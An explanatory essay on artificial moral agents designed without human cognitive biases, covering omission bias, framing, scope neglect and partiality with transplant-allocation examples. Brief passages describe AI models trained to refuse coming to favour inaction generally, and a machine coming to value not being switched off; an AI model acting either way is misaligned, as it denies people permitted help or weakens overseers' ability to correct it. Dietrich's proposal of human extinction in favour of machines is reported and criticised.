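# Artificial moral agents built without human cognitive biases: how their moral reasoning differs from ours

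## What does it mean to build a moral agent that departs from human cognition?

An artificial moral agent is a machine that makes or acts on moral decisions without a person settling each case. Under Misselhorn's definition in *Artificial Moral Agents* (2022), it must recognise the morally relevant aspects of a situation and take them into account when it acts. Her examples include care robots, self-driving cars and a prototype robot vacuum cleaner that takes insects' lives into account. Some philosophers and engineers have hoped that such agents could reason about right and wrong without the known weaknesses of human judgment. An agent that did so would differ from people by design and would sometimes reach verdicts that a conscientious person would not.

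In UK transplant surgery, for example, the health service uses automated algorithms to offer donated hearts and lungs to hospitals, and the surgeon on call accepts or declines. For *It's not necessarily science based*, Jenkins, Hardman and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine of these surgeons and ten of the coordinators who bring them the offers, from all six British centres that do such transplants in adults. Calls often come at two or three in the morning, before a day of operating. One coordinator described surgeons refusing within seconds, before hearing the details. A surgeon whose patient had done badly with an organ from a donor with asthma stayed wary of such donors for a long time, though he knew the data supported using them. Another had noticed colleagues accept organs for difficult patients more readily when somebody else would be operating. Coordinators grew attached to patients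 on the ward, and one admitted to trying to persuade the surgeon to accept offers that looked promising.

Suppose the hospital gave a machine the same donor file and let it make the final decision. The machine would give the same answer at three in the morning as at noon. It would have no operations to perform the next day and no favourite patients, and it would treat the asthma case as one data point among thousands. The machine and the surgeon would sometimes disagree, and the heart would go to a different patient.

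It is hard to say how often they would disagree. Interviews capture what clinicians remember and choose to mention, and Jenkins and colleagues did not count refusals by the hour. Results from other areas of medicine are mixed. *Is there a "weekend effect" in kidney transplantation?* compared kidney offers between October 2015 and January 2017 and found that clinicians declined 73 percent at weekends and 67 percent on weekdays, a gap that chance could easily produce in about 300 offers. *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making* studied 20 outpatient physicians and found a significant effect of time of day on tests and diagnoses in only a minority of them. It is plausible that a tired surgeon would turn down a heart that a patient needed, but none of these studies measured that effect.

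### Moor's four grades of ethical machine

In 2009 the philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, set out a classification that much of the later literature uses.

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time qualifies.
- An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations, usually about safety, in its design. Moor mentions the cash machine that must pay out the right amount and the cockpit alarm that warns pilots of the ground.
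- An explicit ethical agent identifies moral considerations in a variety of situations and works out a reasonable resolution when they conflict. Moor describes it as acting from ethics, where a cash machine merely acts according to ethics.
- A full ethical agent does the same and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (its thoughts are about things in the world). Moor's example is a normal adult human.

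The British offering algorithm looks like an implicit ethical agent because it applies its designers' decision about how fairness and urgency should count. A machine that accepted or declined hearts would have to be an explicit agent if it faced conflicts that its designers had not ranked in advance. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the argument, Moor (2007) allows that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree. Misselhorn would not call watches and cash machines agents at all, since their users or designers supply all their moral qualities.

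Moor thought engineers should aim for the explicit grade, which he regarded as futuristic at the time. He proposed testing a machine's competence mainly by asking it to justify its decisions and comparing its justifications with those of good human judges. Current language-based AI systems can at least take this test, since they resolve written dilemmas and give reasons on request, but those reasons may not reflect how the system reached its answer.

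Some philosophers deny that machines can be moral agents. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that Moor's explicit and full grades are the same, because only a being that can feel could identify moral problems and respond to them adequately. On her account, a being must have experienced pain to understand what it is to hurt someone, and one that feels nothing cannot value anything, so it cannot act for a moral reason. She would say that a robot carrying a struggling neighbour's groceries is following an instruction, since the neighbour's aching arms do not matter to it. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that moral agency depends on four capacities (action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding) and that each can exist without conscious experience. Believing that Switzerland is a country, for example, does not feel like anything.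 The main disagreement is over whether a being could understand why pain matters without ever having felt it.

Véliz points out that if a machine is not a moral agent, some person has to take responsibility for what it does. The machine's status may also affect which jobs people should hand over to it. *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (Semler, 2025) argues that people can have good reason to prefer a conscious decision-maker where relationships or some forms of responsibility are at stake, even if the machine is a moral agent. But people who disagree about a machine's status can still study how it reasons. A system that declines a heart reaches that decision by some procedure, which they can examine for favouritism or a reluctance to act.

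### Biases, heuristics and moral theories

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure in judgment from a stated standard of good reasoning, meaning that the errors tend in the same direction. A transplant surgeon who rejects good donor hearts on some nights and accepts bad ones on others is erratic rather than biased. The standard has to be stated because the same habit can violate one standard and satisfy another. For example, a doctor who fights hardest for her own patients violates impartiality but fulfils a duty of loyalty.

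A heuristic is a mental shortcut that takes little effort and is often accurate but fails in some cases. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. Some participants considered only a few features of the patients' profiles. Others gave each patient points for favourable features and compared the totals. Adding up points works well when the features matter about equally, but it goes wrong when one feature ought to outweigh all the others together. A heuristic that errs in the same direction each time produces a bias.

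In public discussion, "AI bias" usually means that a system treats people worse because of their race, sex or membership of some other group. Such treatment often stems from stereotypes about the group. A cognitive bias, by contrast, concerns the form of the reasoning and can operate when no social group is involved. Designers could remove either racial prejudice or a strong reluctance to act from an allocation system without removing the other. The two kinds of bias overlap somewhat in favouritism towards one's own group.

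Four tendencies matter most for comparing human and artificial moral judgment:

- Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. People who show it blame a doctor more for a death from an injection than for an equally foreseeable death from withholding one.
- A framing effect is a change of judgment that comes from describing the same options in different words, as when a patient accepts an operation that 90 in 100 survive and refuses one that kills 10 in 100.
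- Scope neglect is the tendency to care little more about many victims than about a few, as when a donor gives the same sum to rescue 200 people or 20,000.
- Partiality is giving extra moral weight to oneself, one's family, friends or group, as when a parent saves one daughter before two strangers.

Philosophers disagree about which of these are errors, partly because they hold different moral theories. The trolley problem, a thought experiment that Misselhorn traces to the philosopher Philippa Foot, illustrates this. In its familiar form, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one.

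Consequentialist reasoning means judging acts only by how good or bad their outcomes are. Utilitarians, who hold its best-known form, add up everyone's welfare and count each person equally. They would have the bystander pull the switch, because one death is a better outcome than five. Deontological reasoning means judging acts partly by duties and prohibitions that hold even when breaking them would give a better outcome. A strict prohibition on killing forbids pulling the switch, but many deontologists permit it because the one death is a side effect and does nothing to save the five. They object to pushing a man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley, which is the only way to save the five in a variant of the case.

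A person who refuses to pull the switch in the trolley problem may be following a considered prohibition or showing omission bias, and we can't tell which from the choice alone. So "an agent without omission bias" is less neutral than it sounds. On a consequentialist view, a designer who makes an agent weigh harm from action and harm from inaction equally has corrected a mistake, but many deontologists would say the designer has removed a moral principle.

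### Departures by design and by accident

Designers can deliberately depart from human cognition by removing a tendency such as omission bias. In the surgeon's choice, let *a* be the chance that the patient dies if the surgeon accepts the heart, and *w* the chance that the patient dies if the surgeon declines it and waits. An agent that weighs harm from acting *k* times as heavily as harm from not acting accepts only when *k* × *a* is smaller than *w*. If we invent values of 10 percent for *a* and 15 percent for *w*, an agent with *k* = 2 declines, since 20 is more than 15. Removing omission bias means setting *k* to 1, and the agent then accepts. A *k* below 1 corresponds to a lean towards acting, which psychologists call commission bias. Jenkins and colleagues saw signs of commission bias in their transplant clinicians, so a designer who assumed that doctors are too reluctant to act might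 correct in the wrong direction.

Designers can also remove a limit or a motive, such as fatigue, fear or self-interest. Hardly anyone thinks a surgeon's tiredness should affect who gets a heart, and a rested surgeon would probably disagree with a refusal made half asleep. A system without the tiredness can keep the surgeon's standards and apply them more consistently. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) similarly suggests using AI to predict what each side in a dispute would judge if it were not ignorant, inattentive, overly emotional or biased, so that people can apply their own standards better. Humans have to struggle against temptation and self-interest, and Moor asks why engineers could not build robots that are "more like angels than we are". One difficulty is that motives often come with knowledge. The coordinator who pushes for a patient has also spent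 weeks learning how ill that patient is.

A third option is to add a capacity that people lack, such as weighing thousands of cases in the same way. Kidney exchanges already depend on one. Suppose Ann and Ben each need a kidney, and each has a willing donor who is not a match. If Ann's donor matches Ben and Ben's donor matches Ann, they can trade. Trades can also involve more pairs, and in a large pool no committee could compare every possible set of trades. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) gives this as one reason to leave some moral decisions to computers, because choosing who receives a kidney is hard to separate from computing the trades. Its other reasons are speed, as when a car is about to crash, and volume, as with online advertisements that are each too trivial to bother a person with. An agent with such a capacity could share all of a surgeon's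 values and still choose differently, because it would compare every patient in the pool while the surgeon considers one offer at a time.

A working system would probably combine several of these changes. If it accepted a heart that the surgeon declined, it would be unclear from the disagreement alone whether the system chose differently because it lacked omission bias, did not get tired or took more of the waiting list into account.

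Other differences arise without anyone designing them. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Gets the Kidney?* that language models from 2024 and 2025, unlike people, rarely expressed indecision about who should receive a kidney, even when they could choose a coin toss. Nothing suggests that their developers intended this. Unlike a designed departure, an accidental one has no reason behind it that a designer could state and others could dispute, and developers may not know about it until someone runs the right test.

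Accidents of this kind are likely because of how developers train language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots and many software agents. In the first stage, pretraining, developers give the model text, most of it written by people, and the model assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next fragment more probable. After trillions of these predictions, the model reproduces the patterns of human writing in fine detail, including the ways people excuse inaction, side with their friends and respond to a single named victim. Pretraining cannot separate sound moral reasoning from biased moral reasoning, because both help predict what people write.

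In later stages, developers train the model to answer and act by showing it examples of good answers. They also have people, or other models that apply written principles, rate its answers, and then adjust it towards those that score well. For subjects such as mathematics and programming, they reward results that a computer can check. This training can weaken a human bias that the model picked up from text, but it can also strengthen a bias that the raters share or create a new one. For example, a model that scores well for refusing risky requests may come to favour inaction in general.

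An engineer who writes an allocation rule by hand only has to worry about the biases in that rule, but one who starts from a language model must find whatever tendencies it picked up from its training text and ratings before removing any of them.

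## Why have philosophers and engineers wanted moral agents without human biases?

People wanted a moral judge without human failings before computers existed. The philosopher Jason Kawall notes that readers have found such a judge in the writings of David Hume and Adam Smith, and that R. M. Hare later imagined one as an archangel. The best-known version is the ideal observer, which the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952. Firth did not propose building one, but people who later wanted unbiased machines complained of much the same human failings.

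### Firth's ideal observer

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Firth was trying to explain what moral statements mean. On his account, "this act is right" means roughly that any ideal observer would react to the act in a certain way. Richard Brandt, an early commentator, took the reaction to be a feeling of approval. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, set out the six traits that Firth gave his observer:

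- It is omniscient about non-ethical facts, so it knows everything about a case except what is right or wrong.
- It is omnipercipient, meaning that it can imagine and use all of this information at once.
- It is disinterested and favours no person or thing merely for being that person or thing.
- It is dispassionate, so emotions do not sway it.
- It is consistent and reacts in the same way to the same act.
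- It is normal in all other respects, like an average human being.

A transplant surgeon woken at three in the morning falls short on most of these.

Firth required the observer to know all the facts, not just the morally relevant ones, because deciding which facts are relevant already takes a view about morality, which is what he was trying to define. Someone arguing for unbiased machines can drop his claim about meaning. They need only keep the observer as a standard, so that a moral judgment is correct if an ideal observer would share it.

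The philosopher Harrison objected in 1956 that nothing fits Firth's description. This matters less if the description is meant as a standard, since surveyors rely on the idea of a straight line though none has ever drawn a perfect one. A bigger problem is that the six traits settle few moral questions. A consequentialist and a deontologist could both be fully informed, impartial, calm and consistent, and still disagree about pushing the man off the footbridge. Removing bias leaves whatever moral outlook was there before. Firth's observer has an outlook because it is otherwise a normal human being, but a machine's has to come from somewhere else, and later proposals differ mostly in where they get it.

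### Dietrich's better successors

The philosopher Eric Dietrich, in *Homo sapiens 2.0* (2011), argued that people ought to build machines morally better than themselves and then go extinct. He had published a first version in 2001. He headed one section of a later retelling "A modest proposal", after Jonathan Swift's satire, but he defends the conclusion against objections as if he means it. The argument has four premises:

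1. People have a moral duty to become better at being moral.
2. Evolution has limited how much better they can become.
3. Machines without that evolutionary past could pass the limit.
4. Human-level intelligence is worth preserving, even if humans are not.

Dietrich supports the first premise with an account of how children develop morally. A child learns that other people have fears and hopes like her own. She then takes a harder step, which he calls the Copernican turn, and concludes that since she matters and they are like her, they matter too. He thinks this step takes sympathy as well as reason. Nobody has a duty to get better at mathematics or music, he argues, but people ought to improve morally because those who fall short do horrible things to each other and to animals.

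To support the second premise, he points to the preferences evolution gave humans for their kin, for their own group and for mating. He cites the finding that having a stepfather is the best predictor of child abuse, and compares it with langur monkeys, among whom a new dominant male kills the infants his predecessor fathered. He also argues that competition between groups rewarded cooperation within them and hostility towards outsiders, which left people prone to racism. He doesn't think most people are wicked, but he holds that the capacity for wickedness is part of being human and that education won't remove it.

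The argument looks weakest here. Dietrich's own examples of moral progress include the end of legal slavery, a practice that whole societies still thought decent 150 years before he wrote. Human genes hardly changed in that time, but laws and opinions did. As he says, slavery survives illegally, but this shows that progress is slow and incomplete, not that it has a fixed limit. The link between stepfathers and abuse identifies a risk, but it does not show that upbringing and law have no effect on that risk.

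The third premise has a different problem, which is that evolution also hardwired people to be moral, as Dietrich grants. A machine with no evolutionary past would lack human sympathy as well as human tribalism, so its builders would have to add the sympathy. Dietrich thinks this is easier than it sounds. Today's language models do not quite fit his premise, because they learn from human writing and so indirectly acquire some of our evolved tendencies.

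Even if all four premises are true, it does not follow that humans should go extinct. If others matter because they have fears, hopes and pain, people will still matter after better machines arrive. Dietrich answers that humans are a disaster for other life, and cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's 2002 estimate that half of all species would be gone in 100 years if the destruction continued. That is a good reason to stop the destruction, but there are ways to do so without human extinction.

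The shorter retelling, *After the Humans are Gone*, proposes that builders give the machines our best moral theories, those that apply universally and fairly to all beings, so that the machines draw no "invidious distinctions". Dietrich then considers the objection that machines inheriting a finished scientific worldview might never feel awe, since the sun was never a god to them. Without awe, they might produce no art and no great science, and spend their time only being good. He replies that the problems of philosophy, above all consciousness, would still puzzle them, and that puzzlement can turn into wonder. He may be right, but he is speculating about the psychology of machines that don't yet exist.

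### Sums, soldiers and logic

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, made a narrower claim in *Machine Ethics* (2007). They argued that people follow utilitarianism badly because they estimate when they should calculate, favour themselves and those close to them, and overlook some of their options. A machine, they argued, could do better in all three respects.

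This shows that a machine would be a better utilitarian, which is only an advantage if utilitarianism is correct. The Andersons had doubts about the theory themselves, because it can justify violating one person's rights for a greater total good, and they went on to design systems that weigh several duties against each other. The main attraction of such a system is that it weighs the duties the same way every time. But if the weights are slightly wrong, it makes the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas the mistakes of a thousand doctors partly cancel out.

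In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, even if not perfectly. Soldiers sometimes commit crimes out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, and under stress they tend to see what they expect to see. Engineers can build a robot without those emotions or a drive to protect itself. It can then hold its fire until it is surer of the target, because waiting risks only the loss of a machine.

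Arkin does not have to say which moral theory is true, because his robot would follow the laws of war. But his argument depends on the robot being able to tell combatants from civilians, and a lack of fear does not help it do that. The robot would lack pity as well as anger, and pity has sometimes kept soldiers from firing.

Joseph Nadeau took the most extreme position in *Only Androids Can Be Ethical* (2006). He held that an act is free only if the agent has fully thought out the reasons for it, and that only an agent running on strict logic can do this. If moral agency requires freedom, humans don't qualify and androids could be the first beings that do. But his condition for freedom is too strict. A man who grabs a child out of the path of a car has barely thought out his reasons, yet few people would deny that he acted freely or that he deserves credit.

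Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined the usual reasons for building artificial moral agents in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), including preventing harm, winning public trust, reasoning better than people and learning more about human morality. They found none of these reasons convincing, put the burden of proof on the builders, and wanted commercial development paused until the builders met it. Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan disagreed in 2021, and Zacharus Gudmunsen, in *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), considers the question far from settled.

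The critics seem right that preventing harm doesn't require moral reasoning, at least for simple machines. A lift door that reopens when it touches a hand does no moral reasoning. The claim that machines would reason better is harder to dismiss, but checking it requires an agreed measure of good moral reasoning. People have no such measure for disputed questions, such as how much a doctor's loyalty to her own patients should count, so claiming that a machine reasons better about those questions means taking a side in the dispute.

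### An advisor that applies its user's values

Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an artificial moral advisor, software that tells users what their own moral principles require. They designed it as a version of Firth's ideal observer, but it is not a full artificial moral agent because the user still makes each decision.

They start from the observation that people fall short of their own standards. Someone who cares about the environment throws a cup in the wrong bin because she does not know whether its contents will reach a recycling plant. Racist intuitions distort the judgments of people committed to equality. Someone who opposes violence becomes aggressive when his blood sugar is low. Governments also fall short. Outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, although they cause more illness and death.

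The advisor would work in five steps:

1. The user states her moral criteria. If she has no worked-out theory, the software asks what she thinks right in various situations and infers rules from her answers. She could also pick a ready-made version, such as one that a Catholic expert has set up.
2. Filters block some criteria. A panel of moral experts chooses the filters, so that the software does not, for example, advise anyone to kill or steal.
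3. The software gathers the facts that matter under her criteria, such as where each restaurant nearby gets its meat.
4. It works out how well each option meets the criteria and ranks the options.
5. The user takes the advice or rejects it. If it strikes her as wrong, she can revise her principles or her view of the case.

Giubilini and Savulescu emphasize the last step. Suppose a user wants to be a strict utilitarian and the advisor tells her to give most of her income to charity. She might decide to give a third instead, or she might conclude that utilitarianism demands too much and reject it. Philosophers call the goal of this back-and-forth reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and her judgments about cases fit together.

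The advisor keeps three of Firth's traits. It is disinterested unless the user tells it to favour someone, it has no emotions, and it gives the same advice whenever the criteria, facts and request are the same. It needs to know only the facts that the user's criteria make relevant. Its advice is also relative to the user, so "You ought to go to this restaurant" is short for "if these are your principles, you ought to go to this restaurant".

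Giubilini and Savulescu think emotions are useful because they stand in for calculations that people have no time to make and draw attention to features of a situation that may matter morally. They argue that their artificial advisor would do both jobs without the errors that come with disgust or fear. They concede that it cannot make a person endorse a moral judgment or move her to act on it. For these tasks, they suggest aids such as sensors that warn the wearer when her physical state might be affecting her judgment.

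*Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) argues that this plan wrongly assumes users have a stable set of values for the advisor to apply. People's priorities shift with how a question is framed, what they have recently experienced and whom they are with. Someone who has just watched the video of George Floyd's murder may weigh racial justice differently than she did a week earlier. So she is never free of bias when she tries to enter her true values.

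Their second objection is that accepting or rejecting the advice is itself a moral judgment, subject to all the usual biases. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which people's willingness to act on an AI system's verdict depended on whether it matched what they already believed. A user who accepts only the advice she agrees with is just having her existing views confirmed. If the software also learns from her choices, it will offer more of what she likes, and over time it could strengthen the prejudices it was supposed to correct.

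Liu and colleagues also doubt that the filters would work. A rule against racial discrimination would conflict with a user's wish to favour minority-owned shops, and a rule against violence would forbid tackling an armed attacker. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that there will be exceptions but expect them to be rare. Liu and colleagues reply that moral values conflict every day. They also worry that people who hand over their moral thinking will lose the skill, since the advisor would keep helping when a good teacher would step back.

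Liu and colleagues reason from general findings in psychology and did not test an advisor. Their objections are weaker when the user only lacks a fact. The person with the paper cup has a settled aim, and software can supply the missing fact even if her other values often change. The objections are much stronger when the user is torn, because the advisor then has to treat one of the user's moods as a principle. Liu and colleagues see more promise in a narrow advisor for doctors, who already share a framework of four principles (autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice) and whose hospitals keep plenty of records. They are cautious even about this. IBM Watson, which Giubilini and Savulescu had cited as an encouraging example, produced unsafe cancer recommendations and did not take into account what individual patients valued.

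### A viewpoint from outside the species

Gudmunsen wants artificial moral agents because they could help expose errors that all humans share. His reason does not depend on the machines being better than people. Individuals correct each other's errors by arguing, comparing evidence and doing science together, but if everyone makes the same error, consulting more humans will not expose it. He compares this to "trying to dry yourself with a wet towel". Intelligent aliens would be the ideal outsiders, but since we have not met any, he thinks machines are the best substitute.

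The argument has two premises. The first is that a group is better at finding the truth when its members think in different ways, which he calls cognitive diversity. The second is that advanced artificial systems would add to that diversity in a way that humans with good tools cannot.

Gudmunsen supports the first premise with computer simulations by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which randomly chosen groups of problem-solvers often beat groups of the best individuals. This holds only under certain conditions, such as that the problem is hard and everyone in the group is reasonably good at it, and some critics think the conditions make the result trivial. Evidence from real teams is mixed, and a 1998 review of 80 studies found that diversity tended to hurt performance. Gudmunsen argues that diverse groups have an advantage but often fail to use it because they quarrel more. That could be true,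 but it makes the premise hard to refute.

For the second premise, he lists ways such a system would differ from a person. It would have no biological drives for food, status or reproduction. It could have other senses, such as thermal vision, and a far larger memory. Above all, it could combine these in a single process of judgment, as a bat does with echolocation but a person carrying an echolocation device does not.

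Agreement between a person and a machine is better evidence that an answer is right when their errors are unrelated. Suppose each answers the same 100 yes-or-no moral questions and gets 20 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, on average they will agree on 68 answers, and only 4 of those will be wrong. If the machine has simply picked up the person's errors, they will agree on all 100 and be wrong on 20, so their agreement will give no extra reason to trust an answer. The calculation assumes that moral questions have right answers, and it doesn't show who is wrong in each of the 32 disagreements in the first case.

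Gudmunsen therefore needs agents with values of their own. He doubts that ordinary design can produce them, because a system that applies its makers' moral judgments is only deferring to its makers, so he would rather let agents evolve in simulated environments. The artificial moral advisor, by contrast, must follow its user's values, and so it also keeps her blind spots. If she has never considered whether fish can suffer, it will recommend the seafood restaurant, and she will see nothing wrong with the advice. Giubilini and Savulescu want later versions to suggest other values and perhaps to persuade, but the more an advisor does that, the less it is applying its user's principles.

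### Biases of the machine's own

An agent can lack human biases and still have others. Gudmunsen allows that a machine without hunger or a fear of loneliness might still value electricity and not being switched off. Dickerson and colleagues found that language models, unlike people, rarely choose to toss a coin between kidney patients. Such tendencies may be harder to notice than human biases, because psychologists have catalogued human errors for decades but have studied machines for only a few years.

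This weakens Dietrich's argument most. He infers that machines would be morally superior because they lack our evolutionary past, but that past is only one possible source of bad behaviour, and he admits that a machine society would probably contain some bad machines. Arkin's argument requires only that a robot's own errors be fewer or less serious than a frightened soldier's. That has to be tested, because it can't be inferred from the emotions a robot lacks.

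For Gudmunsen, an unfamiliar bias is almost the reason to build such a system. He says a system could help a group even if it decides worse than any human, by raising considerations nobody else had thought of, provided people treat its verdicts as evidence and don't simply obey them. The same bias would do harm in a moral advisor, because the user would mistake its advice for what her own principles require.

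## Which human tendencies in moral judgment are errors?

A designer must decide that a human tendency is an error before removing it as a bias. For example, making the transplant machine weigh harm from acting and harm from not acting equally implies that anyone who weighs them differently is mistaken. The people who hoped for unbiased machines listed many human failings but spent less effort showing that each one was an error.

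With questions of fact, this is often easy. Most people guess that more words in four pages of a novel end in "ing" than have "n" as their second-to-last letter. They must be wrong, because every word that ends in "ing" has "n" in that position. Nobody can check a moral judgment by counting letters, so philosophers and psychologists rely on other tests, of which four matter most:

- **Consistency test:** a tendency is an error if it leads someone to answer the same question differently when the wording changes.
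- **Reflection test:** a tendency is an error if the person who has it rejects its influence after thinking it over.
- **Origin test:** a tendency is an error if the process that produced it gives no reason to expect correct judgments.
- **Theory test:** a tendency is an error if it conflicts with the moral theory that the designer favours.

The consistency test requires the fewest assumptions about morality, but it cannot show which of two conflicting answers is wrong. The theory test can settle almost any case, but only for people who already accept the theory.

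### Wording and order

Framing effects are the easiest tendency to call an error, because people's answers change while the facts stay the same. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether training protects people from them. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, adapted from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease was going to kill 800 people. Programme A would save 200 of them. Programme B had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same outcomes described as deaths, so they were told that 600 people would die under Programme A.

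Among the philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, but only 32 percent did when they were described as lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 percent. Because participants were randomly assigned a version, the answers of at least 47 percent of the philosophers must have depended on the wording.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked participants to rate trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Pulling the switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed a case in which someone pushes or drops a person in front of the trolley. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 percent rated both cases the same if the switch came first, compared with 56 percent if it came second. Half of all participants were told to consider other ways of describing the case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering.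 They took much longer to answer, but wording and order swayed them no less. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems did no better, though that group was small. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed the order effects.

The consistency test works only if the two descriptions are equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 people will die" as "at least 600". If so, the safe programme sounds better in the first version than in the second, and changing one's answer is reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second scenario people saw as on the first, but preferences moved closer to an even split. Experts on framing should also have known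 that the numbers were exact.

The order effect has a partial defence too. People work out principles by comparing cases, so it makes sense for an earlier case to influence their judgment of a later one. But two people who have seen the same two cases have the same material to compare, so the order in which they saw the cases should not leave them with different views.

Few people defend these effects on reflection. The legal scholar Matthew Adler came close by suggesting that thinking in gains and losses may save enough effort to be worth the occasional mistake. That would justify the habit in a busy person, but it would not make both answers correct. A machine that can easily compare the two descriptions also has less need to save effort.

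A designer who removes the effect must still decide what the agent should choose. The gamble saves an average of 200 of the 800 people, the same as the other programme, so someone who counts only expected lives has no reason to prefer either. Consistency doesn't settle the choice either, because an agent could be consistent by always gambling or by never gambling.

### Large numbers and single victims

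In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. People who read that 2,000 birds were at risk offered about 80 dollars on average. Average offers were much the same for 20,000 and 200,000 birds.

Valuing 200,000 birds about the same as 2,000 does not obviously fail the consistency test, since the two cases involve different facts. It does badly on reflection, because few people who saw the three questions side by side would say that the extra 198,000 birds were worth almost nothing. It also does badly under most moral theories, because even a deontologist who accepts a duty to help usually agrees that it is better to help more, other things being equal.

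John Taurek is the best-known exception. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he argued that five deaths are not a greater loss to anyone than one death, because no single person suffers all five. Given a drug that could save either one stranger or five, he would toss a coin. But Taurek had an argument for ignoring the numbers, whereas the people asked about birds probably pictured one oily bird and decided how much to pay based on that image.

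Scope neglect, responding the same way however many people are affected, is an error only when the choice changes how many people get help. A donor who gives the same sum whether 200 or 20,000 people need help may be sensible if her money buys the same number of blankets in each case.

The identifiable-victim effect is the tendency to do more for one particular person than for people described by statistics. In a well-known 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave about twice as much after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, as after reading figures on hunger in Africa. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment with a larger sample in 2023 and did not find the effect, so it may be weaker than is commonly believed.

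If people favor identified victims only because they have seen a name and a photograph, most would reject that preference on reflection, since the children in the statistics have names too. But identified victims often also face a much higher risk. Suppose a mining company can pay either to free a trapped miner, who will otherwise die, or to install equipment that will save two of next year's 10,000 miners. Contractualists, who hold that moral principles must be ones nobody could reasonably reject, consider each person's complaint separately. Some of them would free the trapped miner, because he faces certain death and each of the others faces a one in 5,000 risk. A utilitarian would install the equipment. Building an agent to ignore photographs is compatible with both views, but building it to give a certain death no more weight than a death expected from small risks to many people would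 commit it to the utilitarian view.

### Strangers and wives

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) is the classic attack on partiality towards people nearby. Singer argues that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning ought therefore to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. He argues that distance makes no moral difference, so a child abroad whom a donation would save has the same claim to help as the child in the pond.

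Singer is in effect applying the consistency test, with distance as the change that should make no difference. The test is weaker here than with framing, because a neighbour's child and a foreign child are different people with different relations to the donor, and a critic can argue that this matters.

Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of partiality in close relationships in *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976). He considered a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Some philosophers would have him reason that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams replied that this man has "one thought too many", because his wife might reasonably hope that the thought that she is his wife would be enough. Williams also argued that deep attachments give people a reason to go on living, so a morality that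 required people to set them aside whenever impartiality demanded it would undermine their reason to care about morality.

Singer and Williams disagree less about practice than this suggests. Utilitarians can approve of parents who favour their own children, because children do better when somebody loves them in particular. Williams was not defending favouritism by public officials, such as a judge who acquits her brother, and nearly every moral theory condemns it. Many people who notice that they favour their own race also reject that preference on reflection. The dispute is over whether private attachments matter in themselves or only because they tend to do good.

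A transplant coordinator who pushes for a patient she has grown fond of is acting in a public role, so on most views her partiality is a fault, though a forgivable one. Williams's defence of partiality, which appeals to personal attachments such as marriage, doesn't obviously apply to a machine in her place, because the machine has no such attachments. The defence could become relevant if the machine acted for one particular person, as a family's care robot might.

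### Rules of thumb that misfire

In *Moral Heuristics* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a way to find moral errors without first choosing between the major moral theories. He argued that much of everyday morality consists of simple rules that usually work but that people also apply where the reason for them doesn't hold. Someone who holds any moral theory should be able to find rules in her own thinking that sometimes give wrong answers by her own standards.

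In one study Sunstein cites, people chose between two equally expensive cars. With the first, a driver in a serious crash had a 2 percent chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1 percent, plus a 0.01 percent chance that the airbag itself would kill the driver. More than two thirds chose the first car and so accepted nearly double the risk of death. When the choice was simply between a 2 percent risk and a 1.01 percent risk, people took the lower one. He argues that people follow the rule "punish betrayals of trust", which makes sense for a babysitter who steals but not for an airbag.

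He treats omission bias the same way. A murderer usually wants the victim dead and makes sure of it, while a bystander who fails to rescue someone often does neither. So "harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions" is a good rule of thumb. He argues that it fails when the motives and results are the same, as when parents refuse a vaccine that is safer than the disease.

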